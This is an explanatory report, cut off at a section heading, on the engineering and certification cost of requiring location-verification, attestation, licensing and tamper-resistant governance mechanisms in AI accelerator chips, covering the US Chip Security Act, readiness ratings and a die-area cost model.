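# The engineering and certification cost of requiring governance mechanisms in every AI chip

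## What a universal mandate would require, and where the law stands

An AI accelerator is a chip built to train or run artificial-intelligence models. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip first made for video games. Others are custom designs from cloud companies and startups. A governance mechanism is a function in or attached to such a chip that lets an outside party verify or limit the chip's location or how its owner uses it.

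Some proposals for governing AI include a universal mandate, under which every vendor whose accelerators pass some threshold would have to build in a mechanism of this kind, wherever it sold them. The vendor would pay for extra silicon and engineering, laboratory testing, any delay to the launch, and upkeep for as long as customers run the chips. The closest legislative proposal is the Chip Security Act, a much narrower American bill that in early December 2026 was close to passing as part of the annual defence bill.

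### Smuggling and the location check

American interest in the hardware comes from export controls. The US has banned exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, under two presidents, and smugglers have evaded the bans, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* recounts. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* lists some of the evidence: vendors at a Shenzhen market openly selling Nvidia's H100, fraud charges against three men in Singapore, and a Financial Times investigation that traced $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China over three months. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, told Transformer that a shell company in Malaysia or another third country usually imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. A shipment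 may hold anywhere from a handful of GPUs to 10,000.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang at first said there was no evidence of any diversion. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, he acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

The paper trail ends with the shell company. A check on the chip itself would not, and the method that dominates the debate works by timing a reply. Someone sets up a "landmark" server at a known place, say Kuala Lumpur. The server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its answer with a secret key, and the server measures the round trip. Since no signal outruns light, a reply that arrives after a time *t* puts a ceiling on the distance *d*:

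$$d \le \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

Here *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in Shenzhen, which is roughly 2,500 kilometres away. A fast reply is good evidence because no smuggler can make a signal arrive early, but a late reply proves very little because a congested network also causes delays. Transformer notes that GPS signals, which might seem a simpler way to locate chips, are too weak to get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake.

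Location reporting only verifies where a chip is, while other mechanisms would limit what it can do. Rep. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips, initially wanted both. Reuters described a planned Foster bill under which regulators would write rules for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from booting. The Chip Security Act took up the tracking provision.

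### What makes a mechanism cheap or expensive

The timing test works only if the key stays inside the chip. If smugglers could copy the key, they could use it on an ordinary computer in Malaysia to answer the pings while the chip ran in China. Designers keep such keys in a root of trust, a small protected block that also checks the chip's firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls it) before the firmware runs. The chip can use the key to sign an attestation, a statement that proves its identity and what firmware it is running. The verifier needs to know both, because a genuine chip with altered firmware could send whatever its owner wanted.

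Modern GPUs can already attest to their identity, according to Grunewald, which explains much of the disagreement over cost. If a chip already has the protected key, a location check may need little more than a firmware update and some servers. A vendor whose chip has no root of trust must design or buy one, and then find room for it.

Room on a chip means die area, the surface of silicon that the chip takes up. Factories make chips on wafers and charge largely by the wafer. A bigger die means fewer chips from each wafer and a higher chance that a defect ruins any given chip. Die area therefore largely determines the manufacturing cost, and the vendor pays for added area on every chip it makes.

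The difficulty of adding a mechanism also depends on how far the chip has progressed. Engineers can still add a circuit block before tape-out, the release of a finished design to the factory, though late additions disrupt work that other teams have finished. Changing the circuits after tape-out requires new masks (the stencils from which the factory prints the design) and another production run. Vendors can often replace firmware even in chips that customers already own, so a six-month legal deadline may be comfortable for a firmware change but impossible for a hardware change.

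The last distinction is between fixed and per-chip costs. A vendor pays a fixed cost once per design or per company, however many chips it sells: engineers' salaries, for instance, or a laboratory's fee. Per-chip costs, such as extra silicon, recur with every unit. If *F* is the fixed cost, *v* the per-chip cost and *N* the number of chips sold, the mandate adds

$$\frac{F}{N} + v$$

to the cost of each chip. Take an invented fixed cost of $20 million. Spread over a million chips it comes to $20 each, and over 5,000 chips to $4,000 each. A rule can treat all vendors identically on paper and still weigh two hundred times more heavily on the small one, chip for chip.

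### The Chip Security Act

The bill has a House version, H.R. 3447, and a Senate version, S. 1705. FDD Action, a foreign-policy lobby group, treats them as one measure in its endorsement, *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026). Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version in May 2025. A bipartisan group of eight House members, including Huizenga and Foster, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 15 May. According to Reuters (2025), the sponsors want to require companies such as Nvidia to add location-verification technology to their chips before exporting them.

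The first version of the *Chip Security Act*, drafted by Huizenga, would have given the Secretary of Commerce 180 days from enactment to require location verification on every covered product before export. Licence holders would have had to report credible signs that a chip had moved, changed hands or been tampered with. Within a year, the Secretary would also have had to examine further mechanisms, including "workload verification methods", which would check what a chip is computing, and ways to alter the functioning of illicitly acquired chips. Any mechanisms the Secretary found appropriate would have become compulsory within two more years.

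Later drafts loosened this requirement, and one in the amendment files of the U.S. House of Representatives already accepted on-site audits and certifications by American companies as mechanisms. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the bill. Rehman, who compares the texts in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), quotes a first deadline of one year instead of 180 days, and a definition of "chip security mechanism" that includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Ping-based location checks became one of about four options, and the Commerce Department would choose among them. Rehman, who claims no legal training, objects that audits on a predictable schedule give a smuggler time to move the evidence, and that stronger mechanisms could now take about four years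 to arrive.

The fullest recent text is Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June and submitted for inclusion in the House defence bill. It keeps the one-year deadline and the choice of methods, and adds several limits that greatly affect cost.

| | House bill, May 2025 | Huizenga amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First deadline | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
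| Acceptable methods | Location verification | Audits, attestations by a trusted company, location pings, or others that the Secretary accepts |
| Physical changes to the chip | No express limit | No duty on the Secretary to require them for location checks |
| Kill switches and geofencing | Study of ways to alter the functioning of illicitly acquired chips | No duty on the Secretary to require them |
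| Stronger mechanisms later | The Secretary "shall" require those found appropriate | The Secretary "may" require them |
| Chips inside the United States | Outside the bill, which concerns exports | Expressly excluded |

The two "no duty" entries follow the amendment's wording, which is weaker than a ban. It provides that nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary" to require physical changes for location verification, or mechanisms such as a kill switch that may hinder a chip's function. A future Secretary who wanted to require either would have to argue that the second-stage powers allow it, and chip companies would contest that reading. The list of methods for study no longer includes workload verification, though it keeps a catch-all for "any other method".

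The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets policy and spending levels for the US military. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so members like to attach other bills to it. Huizenga drafted an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* to add the Act to the previous year's defence bill, but the Act did not become law. The Act's prospects improved in July 2026. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported, citing several unnamed sources, that the manager's amendment to the Senate version, a package of changes, would include the Act and two other bills on chip exports to China. The House passed its fiscal 2027 defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, but Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026) described the Senate version as stuck.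 The White House opposed the three chip bills, Semafor reported, while American Compass and two other conservative groups pressed House leaders to keep them in.

Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December 2026, removing the obstacle in the Senate, according to a Politico report relayed by Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). By Faisal's account, Scott was the last lawmaker whose consent the deal required, and House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills. As of 4 December, they had not released the final text. Faisal describes the Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring" for chips shipped abroad, which suggests that the negotiators kept the choice of methods. Whether they also kept the June limits on hardware changes is unknown, and that is the first thing to establish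 when estimating the law's cost.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimate *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the cost of the committee version at $12 million over 2026–2031. This would pay for ten extra staff, at an average of $240,000 a year each, at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. The estimate does not include chip companies' engineering costs. Exporters of advanced AI chips already need a licence, with no presumption of approval, so a new licence condition does not count as a private-sector mandate under the statute that governs these estimates. CBO did count one duty, on firms that need no licence but must answer the department's requests for information, and expected it to cost less than the statutory threshold of $214 million in 2026. The June text would have the Commerce Department study the engineering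 costs.

### Who a universal mandate would add

The Act covers products in certain export-control classes, chiefly 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them, when someone ships them to a foreign country or transfers them within one. The June text narrows this to products designed or marketed for data centres and excludes central processors and most network switches. It also exempts factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Vendors may be able to comply through audits or signed declarations, so the Act could take full effect without changing any chip. An estimate of the Act's cost is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a universal mandate, which would require the mechanism in the product and cover several groups that the Act does not.

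The most obvious addition under a universal mandate would be chips sold domestically. The June text bars any application to chips in the United States, so a vendor could limit its compliance work to exported chips. Including domestic chips might change a large vendor's design work very little, since one design usually serves all markets, but it would multiply the number of chips that somebody has to register, check and support.

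Cloud companies also design accelerators for their own data centres. The Act does not cover chips that stay in the United States. The attestation route fits well for those that go abroad, because an American company that keeps continuous control of its chips can certify that all of them are accounted for. A universal rule would require a mechanism even where the designer and the user are the same firm. Some of the work may already be done. Tom's Hardware, citing two Reuters sources, reports that Alphabet tracks the location of its in-house Tensor chips across its data centres to guard against theft and other security breaches.

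The Act has no exemption for small firms, so a startup that exports a chip in a controlled class must comply just as Nvidia must. But many startups sell their first few thousand chips to domestic customers, and a universal mandate would also apply to those sales, when *N* in the formula above is smallest.

It is unclear whom the rule would bind when a chip uses an open design. RISC-V, for example, is an open instruction set (the set of commands a processor can execute) that anyone may use without paying for a licence, and engineers around the world publish processor designs based on it. A mandate on vendors would presumably cover a company that sells products based on such a design, but the people who wrote the design may have no customers, revenue or compliance department.

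Foreign vendors are the hardest to reach. American law can set conditions on imports and on products that depend on American technology, but a Chinese company such as Huawei that sells Chinese-made accelerators in China has no reason to comply. A mandate that covered every chip would need other governments to adopt matching rules. The June text is narrower than a universal mandate, but it would still let the Secretary waive its requirements if the mechanisms unduly burdened American competitiveness and existing export-control powers had failed to deal with a sufficient volume of foreign chips outside the rule.

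### The dispute over feasibility

The semiconductor industry has opposed the bill, arguing that the technology is not ready. Transformer reports that in July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other trade bodies wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee to oppose "burdensome" tracking requirements and ask for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

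Foster, however, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately conceded that chip tracking is feasible. MIT Technology Review published the interview on 12 November 2026, and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises it. Foster said that when technical safeguards came up, the representatives' reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", but that they "never put anything in writing". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) also reports the latter remark. Nvidia did not answer the magazine's requests for comment.

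This is weak evidence, because it is one side's memory of a conversation and comes from a cosponsor of the bill. But independent experts whom Reuters interviewed in 2025 agreed with Foster that the tracking technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. The CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop" and points to working prototypes on the H100. Nvidia has also begun to market its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. Transformer reports that IAPS researchers suggest the necessary firmware update might cost less than a million dollars and could take as little as six months, while a major change to a chip's architecture typically takes two to three years.

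A prototype on one model of GPU shows that the method works on that GPU, but according to the CAIS Action Fund, the trade associations want it "validated at a global deployment scale", across many customers, networks and jurisdictions. The fund calls this a catch-22, since nobody can validate a system at global scale before deploying it. That is a fair answer to a demand for years of review, but it does not show that the system would run reliably on millions of chips.

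The evidence on a universal mandate has a larger gap, because nearly all of it concerns Nvidia, which has the keys in its chips, the firmware teams and the sales volume. "Of course we can do this" may be true of the market leader, but it is not evidence that a startup with forty engineers and no root of trust could do the same. Foster wants to go further than the Act, and told MIT Technology Review of plans for a bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, verified before the chip could connect. Prototypes that time a ping do not test such a mechanism, because a failed licence check would stop a customer's work.

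## Choosing what the chip must do: four levels of requirement

A mandate could mean a firmware update that answers pings, or a sealed box that disables the accelerator when someone opens it. No single figure can cover both, so an estimate has to begin with what the rule requires the chip to do. The proposals fall into four levels:

1. Location reporting. Firmware on the chip answers timed messages, using a key that the chip already holds.
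2. Hardware identity and attestation. Every chip must contain a root of trust and be able to prove which chip it is and what firmware it is running.
3. Metering or licensing. The chip counts its own work, and may stop when a renewable licence runs out.
4. A supervised enclosure. A tamper-resistant shell surrounds the accelerator, and a separate processor inside it watches what goes in and out.

Each level needs most of the parts of the levels below it. Level 1 also depends on Level 2, because a vendor whose chip lacks a protected key has to build most of Level 2 before it can comply with a rule that covers only location.

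### Whom the mechanism has to resist

The price of a requirement depends as much on the adversary as on the function. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, distinguish owners who would spend little on cheating and greatly fear being caught, owners who would spend a lot but still need to hide their cheating, and owners who do not care who finds out. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts adversaries by their resources into companies, well-funded private groups and states.

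An ordinary company wants to avoid fees and paperwork, and its realistic options are mostly logical attacks, such as altering firmware or disguising a workload. Such a company can still do harm. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped modify cars to pass emissions tests.

A smuggling ring holds the chips where no inspector comes and can pay for physical attacks on some of them. A state can take chips apart in a specialist laboratory. Ansari argues that this does not scale to thousands of chips, and that the more serious danger from a state is a flaw planted during design or manufacture, which every chip in the production run would carry.

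Ansari therefore rejects "tamper-proof" as the standard and considers it enough if cheating costs companies and private groups more than compliance does, and if a state that attacks its own chips leaves evidence for inspectors, much as in nuclear inspections. Nobody can estimate the cost of a rule that demands tamper resistance but doesn't name an adversary.

### Twenty mechanisms on a four-point scale

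Ansari's taxonomy is the most systematic recent survey of readiness. It covers 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Each gets one or more of four ratings, adapted from the technology readiness levels that engineers use:

- currently deployable: a working prototype or product exists;
- near-term: the mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research;
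- requires R&D: it is plausible but has no working prototype;
- speculative: it is a concept without a clear route to a product.

A mechanism can have two ratings if one version is further along than another. Ansari based the ratings on a review of papers published between 2022 and 2026, did no laboratory tests, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

Eight mechanisms have at least one version rated currently deployable. They include cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspection and export controls, and none of the eight adds a new part to an accelerator. Software-based location checks and attestation built on security features that vendors already sell are rated near-term. On-chip metering, hardware-enforced licences, off-switches and supervised enclosures all require R&D. The ratings therefore become less favourable at about the point where a mandate starts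 to change the chip itself.

### Level 1: reporting a location

For the timed, signed reply of Level 1, the chip needs a private key that the owner cannot read, a means of signing with it, and a network connection. Several landmark servers can time the same chip, and each checks the signature against the chip's registered public key. If landmark *i* stands at position *Lᵢ* and its round trip takes *tᵢ*, the chip's position *x* must satisfy

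$$|x - L_i| \le \frac{v\,t_i}{2}$$

for every landmark at once, which confines the chip to the region where all the circles overlap.

Setting *v*, the assumed signal speed, to the speed of light is safe but makes the circles large. Scott Best of Rambus, which designs security hardware, told Semiconductor Engineering for *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that internet signals travel at about two-thirds of that speed. Using the lower figure shrinks the radius of the circle for a 10-millisecond reply from 1,500 kilometres to 1,000. But O'Gara and colleagues warn that an owner with an unusually direct private link could then make the chip appear closer than it is. They propose using many landmarks and repeated measurements to counter this.

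They also suggest that a regulator could treat any reply too slow to rule out a forbidden location as suspicious. This would close an obvious loophole, but it would also cast suspicion on honest owners with poor connections. Some data centres that hold valuable models deliberately have no outside connection and would need another method.

A rule can make Level 1 much more expensive by requiring the chip to work out its own position. In Best's example, the owner of a private data centre surrounds the chip with counterfeit servers so that it calculates a false location. To prevent this, the chip has to authenticate the servers, which Best says requires a security processor that can run full networking software. Radio positioning also adds parts. Mike Borza of Synopsys, which sells chip-design software and ready-made circuit blocks, expects it to raise power consumption and require "huge amounts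 of software".

Secure manufacturing can also cost more than the circuit. In 2020 Infineon, a German chipmaker, studied embedding location tracking in chips, with final programming and testing done in secure rooms at a subcontractor. Erik Wood of Infineon told Semiconductor Engineering that this would have raised the price of a $2 microcontroller to $5. An extra $3 would barely change the price of a data-centre GPU, but it would matter if the threshold were low enough to include cheap chips.

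Level 1 suits an ordinary company that would prefer not to lie to a regulator. It can also expose a smuggling ring, since diverted chips either return a response that reveals the diversion or stop responding, but it does not stop the chips from running. A geofence, which disables a chip outside an approved area, belongs in Level 3 because it needs a way to stop the chip. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, makes the same distinction, arguing that location verification adds no real new opening for attackers but that a remote shutdown could.

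### Level 2: proving an identity

Level 2 requires the root of trust itself. Its parts are a small read-only memory (ROM) that holds the first instructions the chip runs, fuses that the factory sets permanently, a private device key, a random number generator, a cryptographic engine for signing and checking signatures, and a counter that records the oldest acceptable firmware version.

A 2025 talk at the Future of Memory and Storage conference described how the parts work together when a chip starts, a process called secure boot. The fuses hold a digest, or short fingerprint, of the manufacturer's public key. Code in the ROM checks the key against the digest, then uses the key to verify the signature on the first piece of firmware. That firmware verifies the next piece, and so on. At each step the chip can also compare the firmware's version number with the minimum in the fuses, which stops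 an owner from reinstalling an old release with a known flaw.

Attestation builds on the same chain. As the chip starts, it records a fingerprint of each piece of firmware. A verifier later sends a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the fingerprints. The verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the manufacturer's published values. The random number prevents an owner from replaying an old, valid answer.

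O'Gara and colleagues recommend that the chip generate its own key pair, so that the private key never exists outside the chip, and that a registry hold the public key. They also distinguish between two components that vendors tend to conflate in their brochures. A cryptographic module performs a few fixed operations, such as signing. A trusted execution environment is a protected area that can run whole programs, and it is larger and harder to secure. Level 2 needs only the module, so requiring a trusted execution environment would make small vendors buy more than the function needs.

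With these parts, a chip can withstand an ordinary company's attempts to change its firmware. A smuggling ring could still succeed, though the job would be harder than copying a file. A 2024 RAND report by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues found that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack" (quoted in Ansari). Ansari therefore rates remote attestation "near-term" where it builds on commercial features and "requires R&D" where it must withstand attack by a state.

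### Level 3: counting and licensing

The same RAND report proposed offline licensing, in which a GPU would fall to 1 per cent of its normal performance once its licence expired. The scheme had a commercial precedent in Intel On Demand, which sells customers licences to unlock features of processors they already own.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a minimal version that needs no new hardware on a suitable chip. A licence is a small signed file that names one chip, carries a serial number and grants a quantity of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's operations. Petrie's example grants 10¹⁵ cycles. At two billion cycles a second, that lasts just under six days. The chip handles it as follows:

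1. After secure boot, the chip looks for a licence in its memory.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the serial number is higher than any used before, that the allowance is a sensible number, and that the regulator's signature is valid.
3. It permanently records the serial number and adds the cycles to its allowance.
4. It deducts cycles as it runs. At zero it halts until it has another licence.

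The chip has to record the serial number in memory that the owner cannot rewrite, such as spare fuses, because an owner who could erase the record could reuse one licence forever. Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each licence used one bit, a chip with 100 unused bits and a five-year life would need licences that last at least 18 days. In practice they would have to last longer, because the chip loses its remaining allowance whenever the power goes off. A chip without such memory can instead generate a random number at every start for the regulator to sign, but then every restart has to wait for the regulator's reply.

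Current accelerators already count arithmetic operations, memory traffic and energy so that programmers can tune their software, but users can reset those counters, which a governance meter must not allow. Ansari rates reusing the existing counters as the cheapest and weakest metering design. O'Gara and colleagues would add a real-time clock, so that licences expire on a set date and owners cannot stockpile them.

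Petrie thought firmware licensing could reach existing chips within a year, whereas Ansari lists hardware-enforced licensing among the mechanisms that require R&D. These judgements are compatible because they concern different adversaries. Firmware licensing would stop a company that lets its licence lapse and make stolen chips useless to an unsophisticated buyer. Petrie concedes that it is vulnerable to physical attack, and relies on such attacks being hard to repeat across thousands of chips.

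*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a later design that aims to fix that weakness. It scatters thousands of small security blocks through the accelerator, each controlling a simple operation the chip needs, such as routing data left or right. Every block starts with an allowance of zero. It generates a random number, receives a licence signed for that number, checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits, and then counts down the licensed allowance. When the allowance runs out, the block stops its operation and the chip's results become useless. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. The blocks hold no secret to steal, because the public key can check licences but cannot create them.

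Redundancy on this scale requires many licences. Petrie assumes two per block per day, so a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would need 20 billion licences a day, or about 36 trillion over five years. The random numbers are 128 bits long, so the chance that a new one matches any of those 36 trillion is about 1 in 10²⁵. Automated servers would issue the licences, but a regulator would need to keep them running without interruption.

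The intended adversary is a secret private project with a billion dollars to spend or, more ambitiously, a state working openly. No prototype exists. Ansari also doubts that blocks as small as Petrie proposes would have room for the usual defences against a skilled attacker, which is directly relevant to chip area.

### Level 4: a supervised enclosure

Levels 1 to 3 rely on the accelerator to report on itself, while level 4 adds a second processor beside it. In the design that Petrie and Aarne call a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, this "guarantee processor" monitors the accelerator, and a secure enclosure protects both. The strongest version adds an interlock, a component on the only path by which data and instructions can enter or leave the accelerator.

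Suppose an AI developer has promised not to exceed a certain amount of computation in one training run. Before the run, the developer declares which accelerators will exchange data. Each guarantee processor creates an encryption key and shares it only with the approved partners, so accelerators outside the group cannot read the data. During the run, the processor examines traffic through the interlock and can repeat a few calculations to check them. If the run breaks the rule, the processor can block it. At the end, the processor signs a certificate that the run obeyed the rule, without revealing the model. New rules take effect only if parties named in advance, possibly several governments, sign them.

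This takes a general-purpose processor, fast encryption circuits, a random number generator, a reliable clock and protected memory, as well as the enclosure with its sensors and backup power. The interlock's required speed depends on where it sits. An H100 moves about 3 terabytes a second to and from its memory, 900 gigabytes a second to neighbouring GPUs, and 128 gigabytes a second towards the wider network. Petrie and Aarne favour the network card because a third party could replace the card without redesigning the accelerator. An interlock there handles the least traffic, but it misses whatever the GPUs exchange directly, unless the enclosure contains the whole group.

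A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that somebody has opened it, which is enough when the owner fears exposure. A tamper-responsive enclosure has sensors, often a fine conductive mesh in the walls, and wipes keys or permanently disables the accelerator when breached. Only the responsive kind deters an owner who has decided to break the rules openly, but it needs power at all times, including during shipment, and a false alarm can destroy working equipment. If one accelerator in 10,000 had a false alarm each year (a hypothetical rate), a cluster of 100,000 would lose ten a year.

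IBM and others already sell sealed cryptographic processors. Accelerators are harder to seal because each can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and the air or liquid that cools them has to pass through the security boundary. Accelerators also break. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware faults. If technicians cannot open the sealed enclosure, the operator must either install spare accelerators inside it or discard working accelerators along with the broken ones.

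Level 4 is the only level designed mainly to resist states, and Ansari rates it as requiring R&D. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that they find difficult to estimate. The case for using Level 4 against states therefore depends on that cost being high or on inspectors noticing the damage.

### What accelerators already contain

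Chips already on sale have much of what Level 2 requires. Nvidia's product brief for the H100, which Petrie quotes, describes secure boot, protection against old firmware and a way to revoke keys. Petrie infers that the chip must also have protected memory for the firmware version number, though it is unclear how much of that memory is free for licences. According to Ansari's account of the RAND report, the H100 also has keys fused in at manufacture and can produce attestation reports.

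Nvidia's newer chips support more governance features than the H100. Nvidia made its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, generally available in May 2026 at no charge, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). The service supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but it offers attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, which excludes the H100, a Hopper chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* reported that the location feature would also come first to Blackwell, whose attestation is stronger. A mandate covering chips already in use would therefore need separate estimates for each generation, even for the best-equipped vendor. Nvidia also stresses that the software is optional, so a smuggler would not install it.

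GPUs from AMD, Nvidia's main rival, have comparable security features. AMD's brochure for the MI350 series lists secure boot, secure update and recovery, protection for the links between GPUs, and identity and attestation based on DICE, a standard method of deriving a device's keys from its firmware and a built-in secret. For the related MI350P, AMD also advertises confidential computing, which shields a customer's data during processing, when the GPU is paired with AMD's own server processors.

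These features protect a chip's owner, or a cloud customer, from outsiders, but a governance mechanism has to work against the owner, who has physical access to the chip and unlimited time. O'Gara and colleagues therefore want engineers to retest existing components against such an owner before any rule relies on them. Even if a chip already has the component a mandate requires, hardening it may add to the cost.

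Nvidia's and AMD's documents don't show what a startup's chip contains. A startup may have bought a complete root of trust from a supplier, or left one out to save time. Petrie's list of required features suggests what to ask each vendor. Does the chip reject unsigned and outdated firmware? Does every unit have a key that its owner cannot read or copy? How much write-once memory is free? Can the owner reset the usage counters? If a published estimate assumes the answers for small vendors, its result depends mostly on those assumptions.

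### Designs that are not GPUs

Levels 1 and 2 depend little on how a chip does its arithmetic, because the root of trust is a separate block that can sit beside almost any design. The way the chip does its arithmetic matters more once the mechanism has to measure or control the computation.

A wafer-scale processor uses most of a silicon wafer as one chip instead of cutting it into many. It performs far more operations per clock cycle than a GPU, so a licence for 10¹⁵ cycles would permit much more computation. If a chip performs *w* operations per cycle, a licence for *C* cycles permits up to *Cw* operations, and a fair rule would have to adjust *C* for each product. Wafer-scale designs also route around defective areas, because some defects on a whole wafer are inevitable. That weakens one assumption behind embedded off-switches, that a chip with a few disabled regions is useless. An attacker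 who bypassed the off-switches on only part of the wafer might still have a working machine.

In a dataflow chip, the software lays out a program across the silicon as a network of operations, and data stream through it. Instruction counts are informative on a GPU but may be of little use here, so a meter would do better to count cycles or data moved. Analog chips multiply using physical quantities such as electric current, so they may have no floating-point units to meter. Their meter could record how often the analog array runs, but people would have to agree on how many digital operations each run counts as.

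The interlock looks like the most portable of the Level 3 and 4 designs, since Petrie and Aarne intend it to treat the accelerator as a black box. But it can only monitor data that enters or leaves the accelerator. Data that a cluster of GPUs would send over cables stays on the silicon in a wafer-scale chip, so the same interlock would reveal less about that chip's activity. A vendor with an unusual design may therefore have to develop its own meter and its own method of checking, and spread the cost over far fewer sales than Nvidia would.

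### The four levels compared

The readiness ratings below follow Ansari's scale.

| Level | Parts needed beyond the level before | Readiness, April 2026 | Intended adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Location reporting | Firmware that signs timed replies; landmark servers. Assumes a protected key | Near-term | An ordinary company; exposes a smuggling ring without stopping it |
| 2. Hardware identity and attestation | Boot ROM, fuses, device key, random number generator, cryptographic engine, firmware version counter | Near-term with commercial features; requires R&D against a state | An ordinary company, or a smuggling ring with limited laboratory skills |
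| 3. Metering or licensing | Meters that the owner cannot reset, protected licence record, halting mechanism, possibly a clock; or thousands of embedded security blocks | Requires R&D, though a firmware version may come sooner | Firmware: an ordinary company or unsophisticated smugglers. Embedded blocks: a well-funded private group, possibly a state |
| 4. Supervised enclosure | Guarantee processor, interlock with fast encryption, tamper sensors, backup power, enclosure compatible with cooling | Requires R&D | A state, acting secretly or openly |

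## Estimating the chip area and the loss of performance

The parts list for each of the four levels can be converted into silicon area and then into dollars per chip. The silicon for a root of trust on a large GPU costs less than a dollar. Lost performance can cost far more. If a mechanism slows a $30,000 accelerator by 1 per cent, the buyer loses about $300 worth of computing.

### From parts to dollars

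Engineers count logic in gates, a gate being a small circuit of typically four transistors. Memory takes up area roughly in proportion to its capacity. Fuses and analog parts, such as the noise source in a random number generator, come as ready-made blocks of a stated size. The total area is

$$A = \frac{G\,a_g}{u} + M\,a_m + A_f$$

Here *G* is the number of gates, *a_g* the area of one gate on the chosen manufacturing process, and *u* the fraction of the logic region that gates fill after space is set aside for wiring. *M* is the amount of memory, *a_m* the area per unit of memory, and *A_f* the area of the fuses and analog parts.

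The price of silicon is harder to find, because factories negotiate it privately. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* gives around $15,000 for a wafer on TSMC's N4/N5 processes, the family used for the H100, but notes that the information is unofficial and that prices vary by customer. For a 3-nanometre wafer, TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) gives about $20,000 and Overclock3D's *TSMC 2nm yields push past 90% as wafer costs reach $30,000* gives $18,000. Reported prices for 2-nanometre wafers vary more, from about $22,000 to $30,000. TSMC has since told clients that every process from 7 nanometres onward will cost more, according to Culpium's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes*, so $15,000 may now be a little low.

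Yield, the share of dies that work, is even more closely guarded. Overclock3D reports yields above 90 per cent for small memory chips at 2 nanometres, but notes that larger chips always have lower yields. An outsider has to assume a yield for a large GPU die, for example 70 per cent.

A wafer 300 millimetres across has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. The number of whole dies of area *A* that fit on it is approximately

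$$N \approx \frac{70{,}700}{A} - \frac{666}{\sqrt{A}}$$

where the second term removes the incomplete dies around the edge. A die of 800 square millimetres, about the size of the H100's, fits 65 times. At $15,000 a wafer and 70 per cent yield, each working die costs about $331, or 41 cents per square millimetre.

An extra square millimetre costs more than that average because it also increases edge waste and the risk of a defect. A common model sets the yield at $Y = e^{-DA}$, where *D* is the number of defects per square millimetre and *A* is the die area. If *D* is chosen to give a 70 per cent yield at 800 square millimetres, enlarging the die to 801 adds about 64 cents to its cost. Some GPU dies are close to the largest size that the factory's equipment can print. On those, the new block has to displace computing circuits instead of enlarging the die, and one square millimetre is about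 0.125 per cent of the die.

### A root of trust: Caliptra

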